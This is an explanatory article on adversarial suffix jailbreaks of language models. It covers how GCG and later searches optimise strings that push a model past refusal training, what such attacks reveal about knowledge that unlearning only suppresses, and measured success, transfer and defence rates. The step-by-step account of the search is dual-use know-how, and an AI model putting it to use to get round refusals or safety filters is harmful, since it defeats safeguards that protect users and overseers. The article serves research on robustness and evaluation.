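# Adversarial suffix attacks on language models and what they show about retained knowledge

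## What are refusal training, unlearning and an adversarial suffix?

An adversarial suffix is a string of text, chosen by a computer search and placed after a request to a language model, that makes the model give a reply it would otherwise withhold. The string usually looks like nonsense to a human reader. Researchers first used such strings to get chat models to comply with requests they normally refuse. Later they used them on models trained to forget a subject, to test whether the models still retained knowledge of it.

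In a harmless example, a developer trains a chat model to forget a novel. When a user asks who the hero's godfather is, the model replies that it has no information about any such character. The user then repeats the question with a line of gibberish after it, and the model outputs the godfather's full name.

That example is invented, but experiments have produced similar results. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) questioned a model that had undergone unlearning of the Harry Potter books. When asked for Harry's two best friends, the model answered "Sarah and Tom", but under attack it answered Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger. The attack altered the numerical vectors that represent text inside the model, which an ordinary user cannot do. However, in *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, To and Le (2025) extracted details of the books from unlearned models using suffixes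 made of ordinary text.

The name may have been stored in the model all along, but the second answer doesn't prove it. A computer chose the gibberish by trying a great many candidates, so the string itself might have steered the model to the name. The name might also have been easy to guess. We need a few terms to distinguish these possibilities.

### Tokens and the opening of a reply

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. How the text is divided depends on details that people overlook. Eldan and Russinovich (2023) mention in *Who's Harry Potter?* that Meta's Llama 2 encodes "Harry" differently depending on whether a space comes before it.

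Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary as the next token. A program picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. After the words "Harry Potter's two best friends are", for instance, the original Llama 2 puts almost all of its probability on "Ron" and "Hermione". The probability of a whole reply $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$ is the product of the single steps:

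$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each factor depends on the tokens already in place, including those the model has just produced, so the first words of a reply strongly affect what follows. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model opens its reply to some request with "Sorry" 99% of the time and "Sure" 1% of the time. After "Sorry" it always refuses, and after "Sure" it answers 70% of the time. The chance of an answer is then 0.01 × 0.7, or 0.7%. A string that raises the chance of "Sure" to 90% raises the chance of an answer to 63%, even if the model still answers only 70% of the time after "Sure".

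Most suffix searches look for tokens that make the model more likely to begin its response with an affirmative target, such as "Sure, here is", and then let it continue from there. The best-known search method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from 2023. Some variants put the string before the request, as a prefix. The term "optimised string" covers both prefixes and suffixes.

### Refusal training and access to the model

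Pretraining on internet text sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and leaves the model with some knowledge that its developer does not want it to share. Refusal training is further training that teaches a chat model to decline harmful requests. One common method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses examples that each contain a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected reply. The training makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model as the reference point.

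Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, trained a model to refuse using pairs of preferred and rejected replies. For questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, the preferred reply was one of 80 stock refusals and the rejected reply was the correct answer. For harmless questions from neighbouring fields, the correct answer was preferred and the refusal was rejected. This training changes which reply is more probable, but no step in it aims to remove the answer from the weights.

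How much an outsider can find out about such a model depends on their access. With black-box access, a person sends text and gets text back, sometimes with the scores behind the token probabilities. White-box access means having the weights, which lets a person retrain the model, read or alter its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text), and calculate gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would change the output. GCG uses gradients, so the search needs white-box access to some model, but the finished suffix is plain text that anyone can type.

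### Unlearning

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, specified knowledge. Much of the dispute in this field is about whether unlearning removes the knowledge or only stops the model from showing it.

Developers have several reasons to want unlearning. Copyright holders may object to the use of their books, and Article 17 of the EU's data protection regulation gives individuals a right to have their personal data erased. Another reason is safety. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They observed that adversarial prompts can defeat refusal training, and argued that an unlearned model is inherently safer because even a user who gets past its refusals can't extract knowledge it no longer has. This benefit depends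 on unlearning actually removing the knowledge.

The material to be removed is the forget set, and the material to be kept is the retain set. Three models then come into play. The original model is the one before unlearning and the unlearned model is the one after it. The control model never saw the forget set at all. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, define the task with these three. If $p^*$ is the distribution of outputs from a model retrained without the forget set, unlearning should find

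$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*)$$

where $D$ measures the distance between two distributions and $\mathcal{P}$ contains the candidates that a given method can reach. The ideal, in other words, is to match the control model on every input, which includes behaving normally on everything outside the forget set.

Researchers rarely have a control model. Eldan and Russinovich report that pretraining the Llama 2 model they used took more than 184,000 GPU-hours, while their unlearning procedure took about one. Retraining from scratch for comparison would defeat the purpose of unlearning. To and Le instead used a separate model pretrained without the Harry Potter books, though it differs from their test models in other ways too. Researchers can also use invented facts. With TOFU, a benchmark with questions about 200 fictitious authors, they first teach a model the invented material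 and then try to remove it, so a copy from before the teaching can serve as the control.

"Unlearning" also covers three different aims, which Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, keep apart:

- Exact unlearning seeks a model equivalent to one trained on the retain set alone.
- Approximate unlearning seeks to reduce the statistical influence of the forget set, without a guarantee that every trace is gone.
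- Heuristic unlearning has a looser goal, closer to refusal training: a model that declines to produce the content of the forget set.

A successful suffix means something different for each aim. If the aim was only to stop the model from producing certain content, a reply containing that content is a failure. If the aim was to match a control model, the reply is evidence whose strength depends on how the control model would have responded to the same prompt.

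### Four unlearning methods

The simplest unlearning method is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to lower the probability of each token in the forget set. Eldan and Russinovich give two reasons it suited their purpose badly. Lowering the probability of "Ron" as one of Harry's best friends mostly raises the probability of "Hermione". Lowering the probability of "Harry" in "My name is Harry" damages the model's understanding of the phrase "my name is" as well as its memory of the book. Later methods try to be more selective.

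**RMU** (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) retrains some of a model's lower layers so that text on a forget-set topic produces activations close to a fixed noise vector. Łucki and colleagues describe a second term in the training objective that keeps activations on retain-set text close to the original model's, to confine the disruption to the unwanted topic.

**NPO** (Negative Preference Optimization) takes the DPO objective and drops the preferred reply, leaving only an answer $y$ that the model should stop giving. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, minimise a loss that can be written as

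$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $r$ is the probability of $y$ under the model in training divided by its probability under the original model, $\beta$ is a positive constant, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the forget set. The loss falls as the unwanted answer becomes less probable than it was in the original, and the push fades as the gap grows, which, according to *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026), prevents the collapse that long runs of gradient ascent cause.

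**The "Who's Harry Potter" method** trains a model to continue text from the Harry Potter books with generic predictions instead of details from the series. Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 list about 1,500 names and phrases specific to the series and give a generic substitute for each, such as "Skyball" for Quidditch and "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts. They recorded the original model's predictions on the substituted text, then fine-tuned it to make similar predictions on the real text. They also trained a second copy further on the books and lowered the score of any token that this copy scored higher than the original did, since the increase suggested that the token was specific to the novels.

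A **task vector** represents what a model learns from further training as a direction in weight space. The developer trains a copy of the model further on the forget set, computes the difference $\Delta\theta$ between the copy's weights and the original weights $\theta_0$, and subtracts a multiple of that difference from the original weights, which gives $\theta_0 - \lambda\Delta\theta$.

Ren and colleagues classify unlearning methods by their intended effect. They count NPO and task vectors as attempts to remove knowledge, and RMU as an attempt to suppress it, meaning that the model may still encode the knowledge but should not output it. A method intended to remove knowledge may only suppress it.

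### Two meanings of "shallow" and three of "knows"

"Shallow" means different things when people apply it to refusal and to unlearning. Shallow refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens of the reply, so a model that is kept from opening with "Sorry" puts up little further resistance. Shallow unlearning changes what the model says without removing the underlying knowledge from its weights. Neither implies the other. For example, a model could resist throughout a long reply and still have every fact intact in its weights.

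"The model knows it" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the model gives the fact when asked, or that some input, however odd, makes it give the fact. It can also mean that someone with white-box access can decode the fact from the weights or activations, even if it never appears in a reply. Łucki and colleagues decoded knowledge from activations with the logit lens, which converts a model's activations at an intermediate layer directly into scores for vocabulary words. Li and colleagues instead trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to pick the right answer from the activations.

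Some tests fall between these senses. On WMDP, Łucki and colleagues count whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the model's answer, even if the model would have refused in conversation. The score therefore reflects knowledge that the model would not have shown if simply asked, and a model with no knowledge would still get about a quarter of the questions right.

Knowledge is suppressed if it is in the weights but does not show in ordinary replies, and absent if it is not in the weights. The invented godfather is a case of the second sense of "knows", and the question is whether we can tell from it if the model's knowledge was suppressed or absent.

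### The inference from a working suffix to retained knowledge

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Asked plainly for a fact from the forget set, the unlearned model does not give it.
2. Asked the same question with an optimised string added, the same model gives the fact.
3. Adding the string changes the input and leaves the weights as they were.
4. The test does not supply the fact, whether through the question, the string or the search that produced the string.
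5. A control model that never saw the forget set would not give the fact under an equally thorough search.
6. Correct and specific information in a reply comes from the input, from the weights or from chance.

The fact was in the unlearned model's weights before anyone added the string, so unlearning had suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

An experimenter can check premises 1 and 2 by running the model, and premise 3 holds by the design of the attack. Premise 4 excludes what Feng and colleagues call information injection, where the test itself supplies the answer that is then credited to the model. Premise 5 deals with lucky guesses and with facts that a model could work out from the retain set.

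Published versions of the argument tend to be shorter. Łucki and colleagues reason that their methods, apart from fine-tuning, do not modify the weights, so they can only reach knowledge that remained in the weights after unlearning. They go almost directly from premise 3 to the conclusion and leave premises 4 and 5 unstated.

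## How is an adversarial suffix found?

Premise 4 requires that the search for the string did not supply the fact. GCG searches for a string that makes the model likely to begin its reply with a chosen opening, and that opening need not contain the answer. For the question about the hero's godfather, the opening could be "Sure, here is the name of the hero's godfather:", which leaves the model to produce the name.

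*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG as a simple extension of earlier methods. According to *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025), the program starts with an arbitrary string of fixed length and repeatedly looks for better tokens to put in it. The program produces the suffix without a person writing it or needing to understand it.

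### The objective

Call the request $x$, the suffix $s$ and the target $y^*$, which has $H$ tokens. Zou and colleagues look for the suffix that minimises the negative log-probability of the target:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log P(y^* \mid x, s) = -\sum_{t=1}^{H} \log P(y^*_t \mid x, s, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1})$$

This number is the loss. It is zero when the model's chance of opening with the target is 100%, about 0.7 when it is 50%, and about 4.6 when it is 1%. The search can change only $s$, not the request or the text that a chat program puts around a user's message. That text includes the marker that comes after the suffix and opens the model's turn. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, point out that this marker makes an attack much harder, because the attacker doesn't control the tokens directly before the reply.

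Computing the loss takes a single run of the model. The program appends the target to the prompt and reads the probability the model assigns to each target token. Scoring a complete reply would take far longer, since the model would first have to generate it one token at a time.

Zou and colleagues give two reasons for not using a complete answer as the target. A request usually has many acceptable answers, and the model may assign a higher probability to another one than to the one the experimenter wrote. A suffix fitted to one answer would also be little use for other requests. A third reason applies to tests of retained knowledge, where a target containing the answer would break premise 4.

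The target restates the request to keep the model on the subject. If the target were only the first token, "Sure", the search could succeed with a suffix that cancels the request, such as Zou and colleagues' example, which amounts to "Nevermind, tell me a joke". The model would output "Sure" and then a joke, and the loss would be low. The longer target makes this much less likely to work, because a model that is no longer answering the question about the godfather will rarely continue with "here is the name of the hero's godfather". The loss still covers only the target, so a suffix with a very low loss can lead to a wrong name, or to a refusal one sentence later.

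### Why the search can't try everything

Text is awkward to search because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. An image's pixels can change by tiny amounts, so a program can nudge them all slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss. Carlini and colleagues attacked several image-reading models this way and succeeded every time. But a program can change a suffix only by replacing whole tokens, and there are roughly $10^{90}$ possible 20-token suffixes with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the size of Llama 2's.

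A more modest plan would be to test every replacement of a single token, keep the best one, and repeat. For a 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each round would require running the model on 640,000 possible swaps. GCG approximates this plan by estimating the effect of all the swaps at once, then running the model on a small number of the promising ones.

### One step of GCG

The estimate represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token in use and 0 everywhere else. Normally a model uses a token's number to look up a row in a table of embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) explain in *ADAPT* that multiplying the one-hot vector by the table gives the same row. Unlike the lookup, the multiplication has a derivative, so the program can calculate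 how the loss would respond if the 1 began to shift towards another entry.

One forward and one backward pass through the model give this gradient for every position and every token. Write $g_{i,b}$ for the entry for token $b$ at position $i$. If the position currently holds token $a$, the estimated change in loss from swapping $a$ for $b$ is

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx g_{i,b} - g_{i,a}$$

All swaps at the same position share the term $g_{i,a}$, so the program can rank them by $g_{i,b}$ alone. The most negative entries correspond to the largest predicted drops in loss.

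The estimate is linear, and this is its weakness. A gradient measures the slope at the current string. Strictly, it describes what would happen if the input became 99.9% of one token and 0.1% of another, and no real text contains such a blend. A swap goes all the way to the other token, and the loss may curve on the way. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, write the estimate as a first-order Taylor expansion. If $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the embeddings of the two tokens, then

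$$\mathcal{L}(w_b) \approx \mathcal{L}(w_a) + \nabla\mathcal{L}(w_a)^{\top}(w_b - w_a)$$

The expansion leaves out the terms that describe curvature, and these tend to matter more the further apart the two embeddings are. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to propose swaps. With the settings that Zou and colleagues used in 2023, one step goes like this:

1. Compute the gradient for the current suffix.
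2. At each of the 20 positions, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative entries. That makes 5,120 swaps in all.
3. Draw 512 swaps at random from the shortlists. Each one gives a candidate suffix that differs from the current suffix in one token.
4. Run the model on every candidate and compute its exact loss.
5. Make the candidate with the lowest loss the new suffix.

The search repeats this step 500 times. Each step tests about a tenth of the shortlisted swaps, or 0.08% of all possible swaps. All 500 steps need 256,000 exact tests, less than half of what one round of the exhaustive plan would take.

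At each step, the published algorithm picks the candidate with the lowest loss without comparing it to the current suffix. If all 512 candidates are worse, it still switches to the best of them, so the loss can go up.

### A worked example with four words

Suppose a developer has trained a small model to decline questions about cheese. The request is "Name a French cheese" and the target is "Sure, here is a French cheese:". The suffix has two positions, each filled by one of four words: "lamp", "moss", "tin" or "fig". The search starts from "lamp lamp", where the loss is 4.0 and the chance of the target is 1.8%. The program shortlists two words per position and tests three swaps per step. The numbers are invented.

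At position 1 the gradient entries are 0.5 for "lamp", −2.5 for "moss", −0.7 for "tin" and 1.1 for "fig". At position 2 they are 0.3, −0.1, −1.2 and −0.5, in the same order. Subtracting the entry for "lamp" gives the estimated changes:

| Swap | Estimated change | Estimated loss | Shortlisted | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1, "lamp" to "moss" | −3.0 | 1.0 | yes | 4.6 |
| Position 1, "lamp" to "tin" | −1.2 | 2.8 | yes | 3.1 |
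| Position 1, "lamp" to "fig" | +0.6 | 4.6 | no | untested |
| Position 2, "lamp" to "moss" | −0.4 | 3.6 | no | untested |
| Position 2, "lamp" to "tin" | −1.5 | 2.5 | yes | untested |
| Position 2, "lamp" to "fig" | −0.8 | 3.2 | yes | 2.3 |

According to the gradient, replacing "lamp" with "moss" at position 1 would sharply reduce the loss, to an estimated 1.0. The exact test gives 4.6, which is higher than the starting loss, so the program rejects the swap. The estimate was wrong because the loss falls steeply at first in the direction from "lamp" to "moss" but rises again before reaching "moss".

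The best of the three tested swaps is "fig" at position 2, although it had the weakest estimate on the shortlist. The suffix becomes "lamp fig", the loss is now 2.3, and the chance of the target rises from 1.8% to 10%. The program then computes a new gradient, because the old one was computed at "lamp lamp".

The random draw left out "tin" at position 2, so the program did not test it. That swap may have given an even lower loss than "fig", but now that the program has switched to "fig", it may never test the string with "tin". A search that ends with a high loss has therefore tested only a small sample of the possible suffixes.

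### One suffix for many requests and several models

So far the search has fitted the suffix to one request. Zou and colleagues also searched for universal suffixes, which work for many requests. Each request $j$ gets its own target, which restates that request, and the search minimises the sum of the losses:

$$\min_{s} \sum_{j} \mathcal{L}_j(s)$$

The steps are the same for several requests, except that the program adds up the gradients from all of them to make the shortlists, then adds up the exact losses to pick the best candidate. Before adding the gradients, it limits each one to the same maximum length so that a single request with a very large gradient can't determine the shortlists alone. The search begins with one request and adds the next only when the suffix succeeds on all the requests so far, which worked better for Zou and colleagues than starting with the whole set.

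Each additional model adds another set of losses to the sum. The models should share a tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, so that a given entry in each model's gradient refers to the same token. Zou and colleagues searched on 25 requests and two sizes of Vicuna, an open chat model built on Llama, and in a further run they added two sizes of another open model, Guanaco. Each step evaluates every candidate on every request and model, so 512 candidates, 25 requests and two models require 25,600 evaluations.

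A suffix found on one model can be used on another because it consists of ordinary tokens. Zou and colleagues found that suffixes from open models often worked on commercial models whose weights they did not have. An attack that alters the vectors inside a model, like the one that recovered Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger, produces numbers that are meaningless in a model with different embeddings.

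A universal suffix is also easier to reconcile with premise 4 than a suffix found for a single question. Twenty tokens leave little room for the answers to 25 different questions. Zou and colleagues' suffix also worked on most of the 100 requests they tried that were not among the 25, and the search can't have fitted the suffix to those.

### Earlier searches

The gradient estimate comes from work on text classifiers. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) looked for the smallest edits that would make a classifier mislabel a news story. Changing one letter of "mood" in a story about the hundredth birthday of the South African township Soweto switched the classifier's label from "World" to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence. They estimated the effect of every possible letter change from one forward and one backward pass, whereas an exact method would have had to run the classifier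 once for each change.

HotFlip edited one text at a time. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues looked for short strings that would cause the same error on any input. They averaged the gradient over a batch of examples, used it to pick the most promising tokens for each position, and chose among those by computing the actual loss. Placing three words before positive film reviews reduced a classifier's accuracy on them from 86% to 29%.

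In another test, Wallace and colleagues averaged the gradients of two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The single words they found also fooled a third model that was not used in the search. Many of these words matched known quirks of the training data, where certain words tended to go with certain labels, and all three models had learned this shortcut. This is a reason for caution about suffixes in general, since a string can work by exploiting a crude habit of the model that has little to do with what the request says.

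By then, attacks already used the two steps found in GCG: shortlisting candidates by gradient, then scoring the shortlist exactly. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey of these methods, describes the trade-off behind this approach. Exact scoring is accurate but slow, while gradient scoring is fast but approximate and needs white-box access. Combining them gets much of the benefit of both.

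GCG's closest predecessor is a method that Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) introduced in *AutoPrompt* to find out what a model had learned in pretraining, not to attack it. Researchers usually used probes for this, but Shin and colleagues objected that a probe has its own parameters and may learn the task itself. Prompting leaves the model unchanged, so they argued that it gives "a lower bound on what the model 'knows'". They also argued that badly worded prompts make this bound too low, so they had a program search for the wording.

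On a benchmark of fill-in-the-blank facts, the model's first choice was right 43.3% of the time with the strings Shin and colleagues found, against 34.1% with the best previous single prompts. The inference from a working suffix to retained knowledge has the same form. As a precaution relevant to premise 4, Shin and colleagues searched on one set of examples and measured success on another, so the search did not use the answers it was later scored on.

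At each step, AutoPrompt picks one position and tests replacements only there, while GCG draws its candidates from all positions. In the cheese example, a search limited to position 1 would have chosen "tin", with a loss of 3.1, and missed the better swap at position 2. Zou and colleagues used both methods to try to make Vicuna output specified strings word for word, with the same number of exact tests for each. GCG succeeded for 88% of the strings and AutoPrompt for 25%. Zou and colleagues remark that all the elements of their attack already existed in similar forms, and that combining them made it reliable.

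Shortly before GCG, Carlini and colleagues tried two of the strongest search methods then available, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna. The methods could choose 30 tokens to make the model output toxic words in an otherwise harmless conversation, and they succeeded between 0% and 8% of the time. These results made it look as though refusal training might withstand such searches, but the searches could also have been weak.

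To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built tests that they knew had a solution. They took fragments of text such as "Barack" and put up to a million different token sequences in front of each one to see what GPT-2, an early model without refusal training, would output next. After "Barack" the next word is almost always "Obama", but if the text before it opens a bracket, the model may output a closing bracket. They then tested whether each method could find a sequence that produced the rarest output.

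ARCA passed 11.1% of these tests and GBDA passed 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens, they passed only 30.6% and 9.5%. The tests were built so that brute force would pass all of them. Carlini and colleagues concluded that the failures on Vicuna were not evidence of robustness, and conjectured that a better search would succeed. GCG confirmed their conjecture later the same year, in a paper that Carlini and Nasr co-wrote.

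The same caution applies to unlearning. If a search finds no suffix that brings back a forgotten fact, the fact may be gone from the model, or the search may have been too weak to recover it. Few experiments on unlearned models include a test guaranteed to have a solution, which could distinguish these two cases.

### Changes to the search in 2025 and 2026

Most newer methods keep GCG's loop and change one part of it. Some replace the affirmative target with a different objective. Others keep the target but change how the search chooses candidates, where it places the adversarial string, or how it allocates its compute.

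Xu and colleagues argue that the estimate GCG uses to rank token swaps mixes up how well the move from one embedding to the other lines up with the downhill direction and how long that move is. A distant token can therefore outrank a closer one that lies more nearly downhill, which could be why "moss" failed in the cheese example. Their method first keeps the tokens whose direction is good and only then considers the length of the move. They report that it succeeds more often and needs fewer steps.

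I-GCG, a 2025 method that Xu and colleagues use for comparison, can replace tokens at several positions in one step. For a difficult request, it also starts the search from a suffix that worked on an easier one.

Cardoso and colleagues go further and make some of the proposals without the gradient. They work on interpretability, and search for text that most strongly activates a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to learn what the feature responds to. Half of their steps use GCG's gradient swaps, and the other half use words to which the model assigns high probability at that point in the text. The combination found inputs that activated the feature more strongly than those GCG found. Runs from different starting strings often ended at very different losses, so a single run can get stuck well short of the best string.

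GCG puts its string after the request mainly by convention. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran the same search with the string before the request and compared the two positions on five open models. Prefixes succeeded more often on Qwen2.5 (60% against 45%), but suffixes succeeded more often on Mistral (94% against 71%).

The researchers then tried each finished string both before and after the request. If a request counts as a success when either placement works, the success rate for Vicuna's prefixes rises from 83% to 99%. Some of that rise would be expected from any second attempt. But this one reused the same tokens with no further search, so an evaluation that tries only suffixes can make a model look more robust than it is.

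At each step, GCG keeps one suffix and discards the other 511 candidates, including any that would have led to a better suffix later. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) divides the same total number of steps among several short runs, compares the suffixes at the end of each, and continues only from the most promising.

Xiao and colleagues also object to averaging the loss over all requests. The loss for a request rarely reaches zero, even when the suffix already works on it, so the search can keep lowering the average through slight improvements on easy requests while making little progress on hard ones. When they choose which suffixes to continue, they give extra weight to the requests with the highest losses.

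These two changes raised the success rate of GCG's universal suffixes from about 44% to 79% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refuses more firmly than Vicuna. The model and the objective within each run stayed the same, so on roughly a third of the test requests, the plain search had failed even though a working suffix existed.

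## How often do suffix attacks succeed, and does a "yes" bring a real answer?

Published success rates for GCG range from under 1% to 100%, depending on the model, the search, and what the researchers counted as a success. The search optimises only for the opening words of the reply, so a model can output "Sure, here is" and then nothing useful. Researchers would disagree on whether to count that as a success.

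### Results from 2023

Zou and colleagues built a benchmark, AdvBench, that includes 500 harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to carry out the request, which sometimes required human judgement. Using 25 requests, they searched for one suffix on Vicuna-7B and another on Llama-2-7B-Chat, then tested each on 100 new requests. The suffixes worked on 98% of the new requests for Vicuna and 84% for Llama.

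With a separate suffix for each request, the success rate on Llama was only 56%. This is surprising, because it should be easier to find a suffix that works on one request than one that works on 25. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (2024) reports a result that may explain this. A suffix can work on many requests even if the search used only one, and the best of 50 suffixes from Llama-2 worked on 92% of all requests. If a few searches find a very good suffix and many find a poor one, running a new search for each request will often give a poor one.

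The 2023 experiments also measured transfer, meaning success on a model that the search did not use. Zou and colleagues searched on Vicuna and Guanaco and tried the results on commercial models, with 388 new requests:

| Model | Request alone | One suffix | Any of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
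| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The last column counts a request as broken if at least one of four strings worked: three separate suffixes and a longer string that joined them. For PaLM-2, the researchers also sampled eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any complied, so each request got up to 32 tries. The last column is a reasonable measure of what a persistent user could get, but the middle column is a better guide to how reliably a given suffix works.

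Zou and colleagues suggest that the suffixes transferred well to the GPT models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. They also found that a longer search can hurt transfer. In one run, success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the search, then began to fall, which suggests the suffix was becoming too specialised to the models used in the search.

### Transfer and newer models

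Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested transfer among 13 open models and found it inconsistent. How developers had trained a model to refuse made a large difference. Models fine-tuned on example replies refused many unsafe requests when asked plainly, but were highly susceptible to optimised strings. Models trained on preferences between replies, as in DPO, were extremely hard to break, even with strings optimised directly on them.

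Llama-2-7B-Chat only partly fits this pattern. Meta trained it on human preferences, yet the 2023 suffix worked on 84% of requests. Xiao and colleagues measured a success rate of only about 44% for plain GCG on the same model, and nearly doubled it with a broader search. Some of the apparent robustness of preference-trained models may therefore come from weak searches.

Several differences in method could explain the gap between 84% and 44%. Xiao and colleagues tested 128 candidates per step instead of 512 and used requests from a different benchmark, HarmBench. They judged replies with HarmBench's classifier, a language model trained to decide whether a reply carries out the harmful request. Their prompts also put the string before the request and explicitly told the model how to begin its reply. None of these differences looks large, but together they make the two rates hard to compare.

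Strings that Xiao and colleagues found on Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on 79% of requests to Mistral-7B, 74% to Vicuna-7B and 6% to Gemma-7B. They worked on 45% of requests to Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 43% to GPT-3.5 Turbo, both closed models. Transfer also depended on direction. Strings from Llama-2 worked on 50% of requests to Yi-1.5-9B, another open model, but strings from Yi worked on only 6.5% of requests to Llama-2.

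Mistral's high rate partly reflects how readily it complies without an attack. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent seven open models 50 harmful requests with no disguise or added string. Mistral-7B gave at least partly harmful replies to 46% of them, while four of the other models gave none. A transfer rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for plain requests. We can't simply subtract the 46% from Xiao and colleagues' figure, though, because the two studies used different requests, and Niloy and Rahaman judged replies with a language model they had not checked against human ratings.

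GCG has been less successful on some newer open models. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that its success rate on Llama-3 rose from 2% to over 56% when the search was also designed to switch off the model's refusal mechanism. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, measured 30% for GCG on Llama-3.1-8B, 46% on Qwen2.5-7B and under 1% on Gemma-3-12B. Their own attack rewords the request instead of adding a suffix, and its single best prompt succeeded on 53% of requests to Gemma-3-12B. GCG's near-zero rate on that model is therefore weak evidence of how well it would resist other attacks.

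In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that GCG suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o or Llama-3.1 70B. They suggest that developers may have trained the newer models against such suffixes. The suffixes that also targeted the refusal mechanism still transferred to GPT-4o for 22% of requests, so training against known suffixes may not protect a model from differently optimised ones.

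For GPT-5.4, Wu and colleagues measured the transfer of their reworded requests, which they had found by searching on Llama-2-7B-Chat. With one prompt per request, none of 100 attacks succeeded. With 25 prompts per request, at least one succeeded for 10% of requests. If every try had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $n$ tries succeeds would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

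If tries were independent, a 10% chance of at least one success in 25 tries would correspond to a success rate of about 0.4% per try. Real tries are not independent, since some requests are easier than others, but the calculation gives an idea of how much the number of tries matters.

Wu and colleagues did not search on GPT-5.4 itself, so their transfer results give only a lower bound on what a direct search could achieve. They also point out that commercial services often use separate classifiers to check inputs and outputs. A failed attack on such a service may be due more to those classifiers than to the model's own refusals. Most of the other recent rates come from open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, so they are not sound estimates for the largest closed models.

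### Measured effects of defences

A defence known as RR retrains a model to disrupt its internal processing of harmful content. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that RR held GCG to a 2.5% success rate, even when the search had white-box access, but that the paper's stronger attack succeeded 96% of the time. Testing RR only with plain GCG would have made it look far more effective than it was.

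Other defences change or check the input without changing the model's weights. Niloy and Rahaman tested four of these on attacks that used role play or disguised text. A standing reminder to refuse harmful requests lowered the success rate by 40 percentage points on both models, to 10% for Mistral-7B and 5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Paraphrasing the input first had the same effect on Llama but raised the rate on Mistral from 50% to 60%. A filter for unusual text didn't change the success rate on either model.

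These figures are provisional. They come from 20 prompts per model, so the apparent increase on Mistral is two extra successes. None of the prompts contained an optimised string, the kind of text a filter for unusual input might catch. Niloy and Rahaman also scored the defences by looking for refusal phrases, a method they themselves describe as defective.

### Counting replies without refusal phrases

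A refusal-phrase test searches a reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" and records a success if it finds none. The test is fast and costs almost nothing to run, but it also counts a reply as a success when it avoids those phrases without answering the question. Souly and colleagues cite five earlier papers that defined success as the absence of an explicit refusal.

Suppose a model normally declines questions about cheese. With a suffix, it replies, "Sure, here is a French cheese: France has a long and proud tradition of cheesemaking." The model has agreed to the request without naming a cheese, but the reply passes the test. This is an empty jailbreak. A "jailbreak" is any prompt that gets a model past its refusals, with or without a suffix.

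The test can also miss a plain refusal. Niloy and Rahaman's list used straight apostrophes, but some models wrote "I can't" with a curly one. At least 80 of the 472 replies that the program recorded as successes were refusals missed for this reason, including 49 from Llama-3.1-8B. Removing those 49 lowers that model's measured success rate from 40.8% to 21.2%. A language model that judged the content of the replies put the rate at 18.4%.

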